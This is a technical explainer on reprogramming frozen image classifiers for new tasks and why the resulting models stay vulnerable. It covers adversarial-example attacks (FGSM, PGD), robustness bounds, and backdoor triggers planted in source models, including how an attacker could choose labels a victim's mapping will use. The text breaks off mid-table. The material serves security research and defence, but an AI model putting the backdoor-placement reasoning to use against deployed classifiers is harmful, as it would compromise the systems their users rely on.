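# Why reprogrammed models have no built-in robustness to adversarial examples and backdoors

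## What model reprogramming is and how a reprogrammed model can be attacked

Model reprogramming is a machine-learning technique for making an already trained model (the source model) do a new task (the target task) without changing its internal parameters, or weights. An engineer learns one change to apply to the inputs and adds a rule that translates the model's old answers into new ones. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a set list, and in that setting people also call the technique visual reprogramming or visual prompting. The technique is attractive because it can require training relatively few values. Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, an overview of the field, points out that these can be as few as the pixels of the input, whereas building a large language model such as GPT-3 means fitting 175 billion parameters.

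The engineer chooses the input change and the translation rule so that ordinary inputs give the right answers, which does not in itself protect the model against tampering. An attacker can make small changes to an input that cause the model to err, producing an adversarial example, or tamper with the parts in advance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker switches on later.

### Fitting a small picture to a large classifier

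CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Suppose the source model is a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The classifier accepts 224×224-pixel pictures and outputs one score per ImageNet class. A CIFAR-10 picture is therefore too small for the classifier, and the scores are for the wrong classes.

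Reprogramming fixes the two mismatches with one component at each end. In the notation of Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, the whole chain is

$$F = f_{out} \circ f_S \circ f_{in}$$

which one reads from right to left. The input transformation $f_{in}$ turns the CIFAR-10 picture into something of ImageNet size, the frozen source model $f_S$ computes its 1,000 scores, and the label mapping $f_{out}$ turns those into ten. The reprogrammed model is the entire chain $F$, and this matters later, because an attack on any link is an attack on the result.

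The input transformation has a simple form:

$$f_{in}(x) = g(x) + \delta \odot M$$

Here $g$ brings the picture $x$ to the right size, $\delta$ is a learned pattern of pixel values (the visual prompt), and $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones that switches the pattern on or off at each position. $\odot$ means multiplication position by position.

The function $g$ usually either pads or resizes the picture. Padding places the small picture in the middle of a 224×224 canvas, and $M$ is zero over the picture and one everywhere else, so the prompt forms a frame. The canvas has 50,176 positions per colour channel and the picture fills 1,024 of them, which leaves 49,152 for the frame, or 147,456 trainable numbers over three channels. Resizing stretches the picture to fill the canvas by interpolation, and the prompt is laid over it. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) notes that padding leaves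 the picture's own pixels intact. Overlaying the prompt on a resized picture mixes the two. Most versions use the same prompt for every picture. One refinement, sample-specific masks, uses a small extra network to compute a different $M$ for each picture.

Chen lists two assumptions for this scheme: target inputs are no larger than source inputs, and there are no more target classes than source classes. Reprogramming an ImageNet model for CIFAR-10 easily satisfies both.

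### Translating the labels

Zhou and colleagues write all the usual label mappings as $f_{out}(z) = Wz + b$, where $z$ is the list of source scores. In the first three mappings below, $W$ contains only zeros and ones and matches each target class to one ImageNet class.

- Random mapping makes the pairing blindly before training. "Truck" might correspond to a species of fish.
- Frequency-based mapping starts by running the training pictures through the source model and counting its predictions. If trucks mostly come out as "moving van", then "moving van" stands for truck.
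- Iterative mapping repeats the count in every round of training, since the prompt changes the predictions as it develops.
- A fully connected layer drops the one-to-one pairing. Every target score becomes a weighted sum of all 1,000 source scores, and training sets the weights. For CIFAR-10 that is 10,010 numbers.

There are variants. Chen describes a many-to-one mapping that averages the probabilities of several source classes for each target class, for example.

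The choice has a large effect on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reprints comparable figures from earlier work by Cai and colleagues, all for a padded prompt on ResNet-18, a common and fairly small ImageNet classifier. GTSRB is a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, and CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

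| Label mapping | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0% | 46.1% | 12.9% |
| Frequency-based | 65.7% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Iterative | 65.5% | 52.0% | 24.8% |
| Fully connected layer | 72.1% | 63.1% | 46.7% |

The gap between the random pairing and the fully connected layer widens from 9 points with ten classes to 34 points with a hundred. Comparisons across papers are less reliable than comparisons within one paper. Zhou and colleagues used the same source architecture with padding and got 30.49% on GTSRB with random mapping, against 46.1% in the table. They trained for 60 passes over the data, compared with 200 for the table's figures, but that may be only part of the reason.

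Li and colleagues then tested how much the prompt contributes. They left it at its starting value, fitted $W$ and $b$ in a single pass over the training data with a statistical formula, and reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18. A good deal of the reprogrammed model's accuracy therefore came from information already present in the source model's outputs. Although this result is about accuracy, it is a reason to expect the source model's faults to strongly affect the reprogrammed model too.

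When the engineer does train the prompt, the procedure is ordinary. An optimiser adjusts the trainable parts, $\theta_{in}$ at the input and $\theta_{out}$ at the output, to minimise the average error on the target task:

$$\min_{\theta_{in},\,\theta_{out}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(F(x), y)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction departs from the true label $y$. Only unaltered pictures $x$ enter the formula. No term penalises a model for failing on a slightly changed picture, and no term checks the source model for hidden behaviour. This is the plain sense in which reprogramming has no built-in robustness. If the result turns out to be robust, the robustness came from somewhere else.

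### From theft to thrift

The technique began as an attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) imagined someone who wants free use of another party's classifier, for instance to make a photo service's model solve the captchas that keep automated sign-ups off websites. Their "adversarial program" was a padded frame with a hard-coded label mapping. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the new classes regardless of meaning, so "white shark" stood for three squares in a counting task. With these frames, six ImageNet models counted squares with 98% to nearly 100% accuracy, read handwritten MNIST digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, and classified CIFAR-10 images with 59% to 69% accuracy.

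It is a little surprising that a fixed frame can do this, and Elsayed and colleagues explain why it could not work on a linear model. Such a model computes a weighted sum, and if the input consists of a picture $\tilde{x}$ and a program $\theta$ side by side, the output is

$$v_{\tilde{x}}^{\top}\tilde{x} + v_{\theta}^{\top}\theta$$

In a linear model, the program only adds a constant to the output. This can push the model towards one answer for every picture, but it cannot change how the model processes the picture. Reprogramming therefore depends on nonlinear interactions between the program and the picture, and deep networks have many of these.

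They also reprogrammed a version of the Inception V3 classifier that had undergone adversarial training. This defence, already one of the most common, trains a model on adversarial examples. When reprogrammed to read digits, the defended model scored 97.52% on test images, against 97.53% for the ordinary Inception V3. The defence did nothing in this test, though the test covered only one model and one easy task. They offer three sensible explanations. The program may be larger than the small changes used in ordinary adversarial examples, it aims to give the model a new function rather than cause a specific mistake, and a defence learned on ImageNet pictures may not carry over to digits.

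Later researchers used the method for useful tasks rather than attacks. Chen traces the change to work from 2020 onwards that treated reprogramming as a resource-efficient form of transfer learning, the reuse of knowledge from one task in another. Tsai, Chen and Ho showed in 2020 that one can learn a prompt without access to the source model's internals, by sending queries and estimating from the outputs which way to adjust the prompt. They spent about 20 US dollars repurposing commercial image-recognition services for biomedical classification. Others have reprogrammed speech models to classify time series and language models to classify biochemical sequences.

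This history has led people to confuse two questions. The first is whether an outsider can repurpose a model against its owner's will. In that case, the person doing the reprogramming is the attacker, and a defence is anything that stops them. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes one such defence. Its detector stores each user's queries, compares every new query with its nearest stored neighbours, and blocks the account when they are suspiciously similar, since learning a prompt by trial and error takes long runs of near-identical queries.

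The other question is whether a reprogrammed model resists attacks once it is in use. Here the person who reprograms the model is honest and is the potential victim. A hospital that reprograms an ImageNet model to classify X-rays faces this risk, and blocking suspicious accounts on the original service would not protect it.

"Adversarial reprogramming" has two meanings in these papers. Elsayed and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues use it for stealing the use of a model, while Zhou and colleagues use it for reprogramming with adversarial training added, which is a defence of the honest user. This ambiguity also makes the Inception V3 result easy to misread. The 97.52% is accuracy on unaltered digits, so it shows that adversarial training failed to prevent repurposing, but not how well the resulting digit reader would resist attack. For an honest user the result is, if anything, good news,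 because a model that someone has already hardened can still be reused.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The usual limit for images is that the attacker's perturbation $\gamma$ changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, written $\|\gamma\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Zhou and colleagues mostly use $\epsilon = 4/255$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by up to four steps, about 1.6% of the range, which a person would not normally notice.

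The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, finds such a change in one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(F(x), y)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ at each pixel value shows whether raising that value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up. For a linear score $w^{\top}x$, each change has a tiny effect, but all of them push the score the same way, so the attack shifts it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a 32×32 colour picture, that sum has 3,072 terms.

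Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^{t}}\, \ell(F(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original picture. PGD reduces to FGSM if it starts from the original picture and takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. With more steps, it can follow curves in the loss that a single straight step misses, so it is usually the harder test. Papers write the number of steps after the name, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

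To attack a reprogrammed model, the attacker changes the small picture before the input transformation is applied, and computes the gradient back through the label mapping, the source model and the input transformation. With padding, the attacker can change only about 2% of the positions on the canvas, yet the accuracy of padded models under PGD is close to zero when the source model is an ordinary one. Secrecy also offers little protection. Zhou and colleagues took their ordinary ResNet weights from a public repository, so an attacker could download the same files and would then need to discover or approximate only the prompt and the label mapping.

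*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sensitivity to inputs that makes adversarial examples possible also makes reprogramming possible. Both involve searching for a pattern of pixels that steers a fixed network, towards an error in an adversarial example and towards a useful answer in reprogramming. But a model that is easy to reprogram is not necessarily easy to fool. The Inception V3 model trained to resist adversarial examples was as reprogrammable as the ordinary one.

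Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. At each stage of training the engineer makes fresh adversarial examples against the current model and trains on those:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\gamma\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(F(x+\gamma), y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization approximately with PGD, and the defender solves the outer minimization. A variant called TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs before and after the perturbation.

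A reprogrammed model can receive this training at two stages. Whoever builds the source model can train all of its weights this way before anyone reuses it, which gives a robust source model. Or the engineer can do it during reprogramming, but then $\theta$ covers only the prompt and the label mapping, so the defender has far fewer parameters to adjust and the frozen weights keep whatever robustness they had.

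Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model gets 70 of 100 pictures right and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those, its clean accuracy is 70% and its robust accuracy is 10%. The figure means little without the attack and the value of $\epsilon$. One reprogrammed model in Zhou and colleagues' tests scored 47% under FGSM and 41% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same $\epsilon$. A weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, so a high robust accuracy is evidence only about the attacks tested.

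### Backdoors, and where an attacker can act

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it does what the attacker intended. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training pictures, changing their labels, and training the model on them along with clean data. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to assign every picture with the trigger to one chosen class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong class.

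A trigger and a visual prompt can look alike, since both are pixels added to a picture. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a picture that has both a learned frame around the edge and a small white square in the bottom right corner. The frame is the prompt, which the user adds to every input to make the model do its job. An attacker adds the square, which is the trigger, only to inputs they want the model to get wrong.

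A backdoor attack's success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. This rate needs a baseline because, with ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor already puts about a tenth of all pictures into whichever class the attacker chooses. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, also matters because users would notice a backdoor that ruined ordinary performance.

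An attacker can get at a reprogrammed model in three places.

The first point of attack is the test input. The attacker waits until the model is in use and then submits adversarial examples. This requires no access to the model while it is being built, although knowing the weights makes adversarial examples much easier to find.

The attacker can also publish a ready-made prompt that contains a backdoor, or slip altered pictures into the data from which the victim learns a prompt. In both cases the source model can be clean. Yang and colleagues point out that the backdoor in a poisoned prompt is confined to that prompt, so it goes away if the victim uses another.

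The last place an attacker can intervene is the source model itself. Here the attacker is the supplier, or someone who has altered the supplier's files, and the victim downloads the weights and learns a prompt on them. Learning a different prompt may not remove the attack, because Yang and colleagues designed theirs to survive whatever prompt the victim learns. The source model's ordinary weaknesses also carry over, since a user who freezes the weights to save money does not repair them. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reprogrammed model's error, and one of its terms is the source model's own error under attack.

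## What theory says about weaknesses passing through a frozen model

An engineer sets the visual prompt before the model is deployed, while an attacker chooses a perturbation afterwards and can tailor it to each image. In a linear model, this difference is enough to show that the prompt cannot weaken an attack. It only suggests the same for a deep network, and other theoretical results on reprogramming don't fully settle the question.

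### One prompt against many perturbations

Suppose a source model multiplies each value on its canvas by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative. After the input transformation, the score of a picture $x$ is

$$s(x) = w\cdot(g(x)+\delta\odot M) = w\cdot g(x) + w\cdot(\delta\odot M)$$

The last part is the same constant for every picture, as in the linear model that Elsayed and colleagues discussed. Call it $c$.

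The FGSM calculation for a linear score carries over. With padding, the attacker can alter only the picture's positions $P$, so the largest possible shift is

$$\epsilon\sum_{i\in P}|w_i|$$

and the prompt $\delta$ appears nowhere in it.

For example, suppose a picture has just three values, with weights 2, −3 and 1. A cat with values (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.2, and a truck with values (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores −0.2, so with $c = 0$ the model gets both right. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the attacker can shift any score by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. Changing the cat to (0.45, 0.35, 0.05) lowers its score to −0.1, and changing the truck to (0.45, 0.35, 0.25) raises its score to 0.1, so the model now gets both wrong.

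The engineer could protect the cat with a prompt that adds 0.15 to every score. The attacked cat would then score 0.05, but the attacked truck would score 0.25, which is worse than before. Protecting the cat takes a constant above 0.1 and protecting the truck takes one below −0.1, so no prompt protects both.

The label mapping is slightly more flexible. If the source model computes many linear scores, a fully connected layer can form new weighted sums of them, giving each target class a new $w$. The new $w$ might separate cats from trucks with smaller weights on the picture. But the layer can only combine weights that the source model already has, and training on unaltered pictures doesn't specifically favor a robust combination.

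Deep networks are not linear, but for a small perturbation, the largest shift in a score is roughly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes $|\partial s/\partial x_i|$. These slopes depend on the prompt.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of such networks, shows how. It outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0,\, 20x_1 + b)$, where $x_1$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and $b$ is the prompt's contribution. With $b = 0$, an attacker who can change the pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.05$ can change the unit's output by up to 1. With $b = -30$, the unit outputs zero for every possible picture, so the attacker cannot change its output.

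A prompt can make a nonlinear model less sensitive to changes in the picture, but it can also make the model more sensitive by activating units that would otherwise be inactive. The ordinary training objective favours neither outcome, except where the change in sensitivity affects accuracy on unaltered pictures. Even a prompt that reduces sensitivity only does so in general, and it cannot undo the particular perturbation that an attacker picks after seeing the prompt. For deep networks, then, we should expect the source model's sensitivity to remain by default, though this is not proven.

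### Why controlling 2% of the canvas is enough

A 32×32 picture covers 1,024 of the 50,176 positions on a 224×224 canvas, or 2.04%. The engineer's padding fills the rest. An attacker who submits small pictures cannot change the padding, so it seems as if it should help against attacks.

In the linear model, however, the largest shift an attacker can cause depends on the weights at those positions as well as on their number. Over three colour channels the attacker controls 3,072 values. If the average absolute weight is $a$ and $\epsilon$ is 4/255, the largest shift is about 48$a$, compared with about 2,361$a$ for an attacker who could alter the whole canvas. The shift is 49 times smaller, but everything that distinguishes a cat from a truck also has to reach the model through the same 3,072 values. If the weights there are small, the gap between the cat's score and the truck's score is small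 too, and a small shift is enough to change the result. Dividing all three weights in the example above by 100 gives scores of 0.002 and −0.002 and a largest shift of 0.003, so the attack works as before.

Padding leaves the attacker fewer values to change than an attacker on ImageNet has, but no fewer than any other attacker on CIFAR-10 has. Someone attacking a classifier built from scratch for CIFAR-10 controls the same 3,072 values, which are that model's entire input.

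Resizing does not clearly favour the attacker or the defender. Stretching the picture sevenfold in each direction spreads each original value over roughly 49 positions, so the attacker can reach the entire canvas. But neighbouring positions then have to change together, and their effects partly cancel where their weights have opposite signs. With or without resizing, the share of the canvas an attacker can reach does not guarantee robustness, which is consistent with the near-zero robust accuracy of padded models built on ordinary source models.

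### An upper bound on the risk

Zhou and colleagues proved the first bound on how often a reprogrammed model can fail under attack. They measured this by adversarial risk, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within $\epsilon$ produces a wrong answer. It equals one minus the robust accuracy against a perfect attacker.

The theorem uses a stricter version called adversarial margin risk, which also penalises inputs that the model only narrowly classifies correctly. The margin is half the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score. After the worst allowed perturbation, an input's loss is 1 if its margin is zero or negative, 0 if its margin is at least a chosen threshold $\rho$, and falls linearly in between. If $\rho$ is 1, for example, a correct answer with a margin of 0.25 has a loss of 0.75. Adversarial margin risk is therefore never lower than adversarial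 risk.

Writing $R$ for adversarial risk, $R^{\rho}$ for adversarial margin risk, and $S$ and $T$ for the source and target tasks, the bound is

$$R_T(f_{out}\circ f_S\circ f_{in}) \;\le\; R^{\rho}_S(f_S) + d^{\rho}(S,T) + R^{\rho}_T(f_{out}\circ f^*_S\circ f_{in}) + \lambda$$

- $R^{\rho}_S(f_S)$ is the adversarial margin risk of the source model on its own task, such as ImageNet.
- $d^{\rho}(S,T)$ is the adversarial discrepancy between the two tasks. One takes another model from the same family as the source model and measures how much the two disagree under perturbation, first on source pictures and then, with the prompt and label mapping attached to both, on target pictures. The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two measurements that any model in the family can produce.
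- $f^*_S$ is the most robust model in that family on the source task. $R^{\rho}_T(f_{out}\circ f^*_S\circ f_{in})$ is its adversarial margin risk on the target task when it takes the source model's place in the chain.
- $\lambda$ is the adversarial margin risk of $f^*_S$ on the source task. It is a constant because it does not depend on the prompt, the label mapping or the choice of source model within the family.

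The proof swaps $f^*_S$ in for the source model $f_S$. When the reprogrammed model gets a perturbed picture wrong, either the new chain gets it wrong too, which its own target risk covers, or the two chains disagree. Their disagreement on target pictures is at most the disagreement between $f_S$ and $f^*_S$ on source pictures plus the discrepancy. These two models can disagree on source pictures only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most $R^{\rho}_S(f_S) + \lambda$.

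An upper bound like this cannot prove that a model is vulnerable, because the true risk could be anywhere below it. Proving vulnerability would require a lower bound, which Zhou and colleagues do not provide.

A reprogrammed model can be robust even when its source model is not. Suppose attacks can make the source model confuse any dog breed with another breed, and any vehicle with another vehicle, but never a dog with a vehicle. The source model's adversarial risk on its own task is 1. Mapping every breed to "dog" and every vehicle to "vehicle" still produces a robust classifier, provided the prompt does not enable attacks that confuse dogs with vehicles.

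Zhou and colleagues did not compute the discrepancy in their main experiments, which would have required searching over every model in the family. But they did measure the robust accuracy of their source models on ImageNet, which gives a lower bound on $R^{\rho}_S(f_S)$. Their three ordinary source models scored 0.00% under PGD-20 at $\epsilon = 4/255$, so the source risk alone is about 1. Since the other terms cannot be negative, the upper bound on the target risk is about 1 or more, which holds for any model.

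The result is not much better for the adversarially trained source models. The best of them, a vision transformer called XCiT-S12, had a robust accuracy of 39.86% on ImageNet, so its source risk is at least 0.60. The right-hand side can stay below 1 only if $\lambda$ is under 0.40, which requires some model in the same family with a robust accuracy above 60%. If the trained XCiT-S12 were itself the best in its family, the source risk and $\lambda$ alone would add up to at least 1.2. The discrepancy and the target risk of $f^*_S$ would add to this total. That target risk could also be large, because the engineer fitted the prompt to $f_S$ and has no reason to expect it to suit another model.

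Zhou and colleagues say that the theorem validates their two recommendations, to start from a robust source model and to add adversarial training during reprogramming. That seems too strong. A more robust source model lowers one term of the bound, and they argue that adversarial training of the prompt and mapping may lower the discrepancy. But lowering an upper bound that is above 1 does not show that the risk falls. The theorem is best read as a list of factors that could affect the risk, and the evidence for the recommendations has to come from experiments.

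### When reprogramming works at all

Other theoretical work examines which models can be reprogrammed. This is relevant to robustness because learning a prompt and finding an attack are very similar calculations.

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) study a single padded frame with a fixed label mapping. For each training picture $i$, they take the gradient $g_i$ of the loss at the frame positions and approximate the loss as linear. A prompt $\delta$ then changes the average loss by $\delta\cdot\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. With prompt values limited to the range −1 to 1, the best choice is $-\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)$, which reduces the average loss by $\|\bar g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $\bar g$.

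If different pictures call for opposite changes, their gradients cancel in the average and no single prompt does much good. Zheng and colleagues measure this with an alignment score:

$$r = \frac{\|\bar g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_1}$$

If two pictures have gradients (1, −1) and (1, 1), the average gradient is (1, 0) and $r$ is 1/2. The denominator is the reduction that would come from giving each picture its own pattern, under the same approximation, so $r$ compares one shared pattern with many tailored ones and never exceeds 1. In the linear cat-and-truck model, with equal numbers of cats and trucks and the model undecided about every picture, half of the gradients are exact opposites of the other half, so $r$ is zero. This fits the earlier finding that one cannot reprogram a linear model.

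They tested the idea on 14 combinations of model, source task and target task, learning each prompt from 5,000 pictures and testing it on 1,000. Some of their results follow. The Arabic digits come from MNIST and the Chinese digits from the HCL2000 database.

| Source task | Target task | Model | Clean accuracy | Alignment after training the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 21.1% |
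| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 11.3% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| None (random weights) | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 3.4% |

Across all 14 combinations, the correlation between accuracy and alignment after training was 0.98. Similarity between the tasks did not help. A model trained on Chinese digits was far harder to repurpose for Arabic digits than a model trained on photographs. The size of the frame mattered somewhat. Shrinking the canvas available to the prompt from 224×224 to 64×64 lowered AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST from 90.1% to 76.5%.

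Alignment measured before the prompt is trained predicts accuracy much less well. The correlation was not statistically significant, largely because the two models trained on Chinese digits and reprogrammed for MNIST started with alignments above 92% and still failed. Englert and Lazić, in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that a correlation measured after reprogramming is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. The objection is fair, because alignment after reprogramming can be computed only once the prompt has been trained, and by then one already knows whether it works.

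The results are even less informative about robustness. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered pictures. Their gradients measure how the model responds to changes in the frame, whereas an attacker changes the picture, and a model could be very sensitive to one and not the other. They note that the same mathematics covers universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different pictures, but they did not run such attacks on reprogrammed models.

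The need for a large average gradient also doesn't mean that every reprogrammable model is fragile. A prompt can use the full range of pixel values, so a model with small gradients may respond to it and still resist adversarial perturbations limited to $\epsilon$. This would explain why the hardened Inception V3 was so easy to reprogram. The linear approximation is also doubtful for changes as large as a prompt, except in models that are close to linear.

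Englert and Lazić take a different route and prove that one can reprogram a network that has never learned anything. Their network has one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units with random weights:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x)$$

The target task has two classes, represented by opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each example starts as the corner for its class, and each coordinate then flips sign with probability $\tfrac12-\tau$, a little under one half. A smaller $\tau$ makes the task harder.

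Englert and Lazić add the program $p$ to the whole input, with no frame, so each unit computes $\max(0,\, w_j\cdot x + w_j\cdot p)$. The program acts as a set of adjustable thresholds, one per unit. Some of the random units push the output the right way for the new task, and others push it the wrong way. They choose $p$ so that it leaves the helpful units alone and pushes all the unhelpful ones down by the same amount. Such a program exists with probability 1 as long as there are no more units than input dimensions. The expected accuracy approaches 100% as the input dimension grows, provided the width, the size of the cube and the difficulty of the task do not grow too quickly with it.

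A prompt cannot change any weight in a nonlinear model, but it can select a useful part of the network and reduce the activity of the rest.

Perhaps surprisingly, training can take this ability away. Englert and Lazić prove that if the source network trains for an unlimited time on data of a certain well-separated kind, its active units all end up pointing in one of two directions. The program then has little variety left to select from. For any pairing of labels fixed in advance, there is a whole half-space of target tasks on which no program can do better than

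$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,e^{-2d\tau^2\cos^2\theta}$$

where $d$ is the input dimension and $\theta$ is the angle between the target task's direction and the one that training gave the network. With $d$ = 1,000, $\tau$ = 0.1 and an angle of 60 degrees, the limit is 50.3%, which is practically guessing.

Englert and Lazić also reprogrammed six full-size image architectures with random weights to read MNIST digits, and reached accuracies between 72.0% and 91.8%. EfficientNet-B0 scored highest, whereas Zheng and colleagues got only 11.8% from an untrained EfficientNet. Englert and Lazić emphasise the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it. In an untrained network these layers have no useful statistics by default, so Englert and Lazić set the statistics using one batch of 50 random images. They also blended each digit into the program instead of framing it,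 so at least two differences in method could explain the gap between the papers' results.

The digit had a weight of 4.6% in that blend, so an attacker who changes one of the digit's pixels by four steps out of 255 changes the blended image by less than a fifth of a step. As with padding, this does not in itself protect the model, because the blend shrinks the differences between digits by the same factor.

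In this theory, a model can be highly accurate on unaltered inputs and still be extremely fragile. In a task of the kind Englert and Lazić use, an input might have 10,000 coordinates of +1 or −1, each agreeing with its class 55% of the time. The best classifier for unaltered data subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements. That total averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is almost never wrong. If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.15 against the class, the average total drops by 1,500 to −500, and the classifier is almost always wrong. Englert and Lazić do not claim robustness, since their theorem covers only unaltered inputs. They take their random weights from a 2021 paper by Bubeck and colleagues about how a single gradient step finds adversarial examples in such networks, but their theorem does not address whether those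 examples survive the addition of a program.

### When a backdoor gets through

Backdoors can be analyzed more concretely because the attacker usually wants one particular output. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) is about how many training examples reprogramming needs, but its setup is also useful for thinking about backdoors. In that setup, the source model returns only its top label. The input transformation determines which source labels the target images can reach, and the label mapping converts those into target labels. A backdoor in the source model has to get through both steps to affect the final prediction.

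Suppose an attacker has trained an ImageNet classifier to output the fish class "tench" whenever a white square appears in the bottom right corner of the canvas. A victim downloads it and reprograms it for CIFAR-10 with padding. The attacker can edit only the small picture in the middle, not the victim's frame around it, so they cannot trigger the backdoor if it responds only to squares in the corner. If the victim instead resizes the picture to fill the canvas, the attacker can draw a small square in the picture's corner, and resizing will enlarge it sevenfold. But the victim's prompt may overlap the square, which may or may not remain recognisable.

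Even if the source model predicts "tench", the effect on the victim's task depends on whether the victim's mapping uses that label. A one-to-one mapping for CIFAR-10 uses ten of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so if the victim pairs labels at random, the chance that "tench" is among them is 1%. The chance is 4.3% for the 43 traffic signs of GTSRB and 10% for CIFAR-100. If "tench" is not among them, its score is discarded and the highest score among the mapped labels determines the prediction. The trigger can then cause an error only by changing those other scores as a side effect.

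These odds are unreliable because victims do not always choose labels at random. Elsayed and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Englert and Lazić all assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to their new classes. An attacker who knew of this habit could pick a label that the victim was certain to use, such as "tench", the first on the list. If the victim used a frequency-based mapping, an attacker could run pictures similar to the victim's through the model and see which labels come up.

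Using more source labels per class increases the exposure. With the many-to-one mapping that Chen describes and three source labels per class, CIFAR-10 uses 30 of the 1,000 source labels. Averaging the probabilities within each class does not weaken the attack much. If the trigger pushes the probability of "tench" to 0.97, the class that includes "tench" gets at least 0.97/3, or about 0.32, while no other class gets more than 0.01.

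A fully connected layer uses every source label, so the trigger can always affect the target scores, but the attacker may not control which class wins. Suppose three target classes have scores of 4, 3 and 1, and the "tench" score counts towards them with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. If the trigger raises the "tench" score by 4 and changes nothing else, the new scores are 4.4, 4.2 and 0.2, and the first class still wins. If it raises the "tench" score by 10, they become 5, 6 and −1, and the second class wins. The weights come from the victim's training, so an attacker who has not seen them might cause a wrong answer but not the one they wanted.

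In the setting of Ye and colleagues, clean training data also leave the mapping unconstrained for any label that no training picture reaches. If the frozen model labels no training picture "tench", any rule for "tench" fits the data equally well, and the victim will see no sign of trouble in the clean accuracy. When the trigger appears, the result then depends on the default that the victim's software assigned.

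A backdoor in the source model can therefore pass into the reprogrammed model, but does not do so automatically. An attacker who expects the victim to reprogram the model can design the backdoor with that in mind, as Yang and colleagues did with BadBone.

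## Experiments that attack reprogrammed image classifiers

Two research groups have reprogrammed image classifiers for new tasks and then attacked the reprogrammed models. Both found that a reprogrammed model is very fragile unless its source model is robust, in which case it keeps some robustness. Zhou and colleagues recommend adversarial training of the prompt, but Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting*, judged it too slow for what it achieves.

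### Two defences, separately and together

Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary source models with robust ones. For each kind, they trained the prompt and label mapping on either unaltered pictures or adversarial examples. The four resulting combinations show the effect of each defence alone and of both together.

The source models were ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50, and XCiT-S12, each in an ordinary and a robust version trained on ImageNet. The main target tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Zhou and colleagues tried padding and resizing with each of the four label mappings. They used 10-step PGD to make adversarial examples for training and 20-step PGD to test the models, both at $\epsilon = 4/255$, and ran each experiment three times.

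These are some of their results for XCiT-S12. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, in percent.

| Task, input and label mapping | Neither defence | Adversarial training only | Robust source only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, padding, fully connected layer | 0.13 (80.72) | 25.37 (53.71) | 31.84 (67.72) | 43.59 (64.04) |
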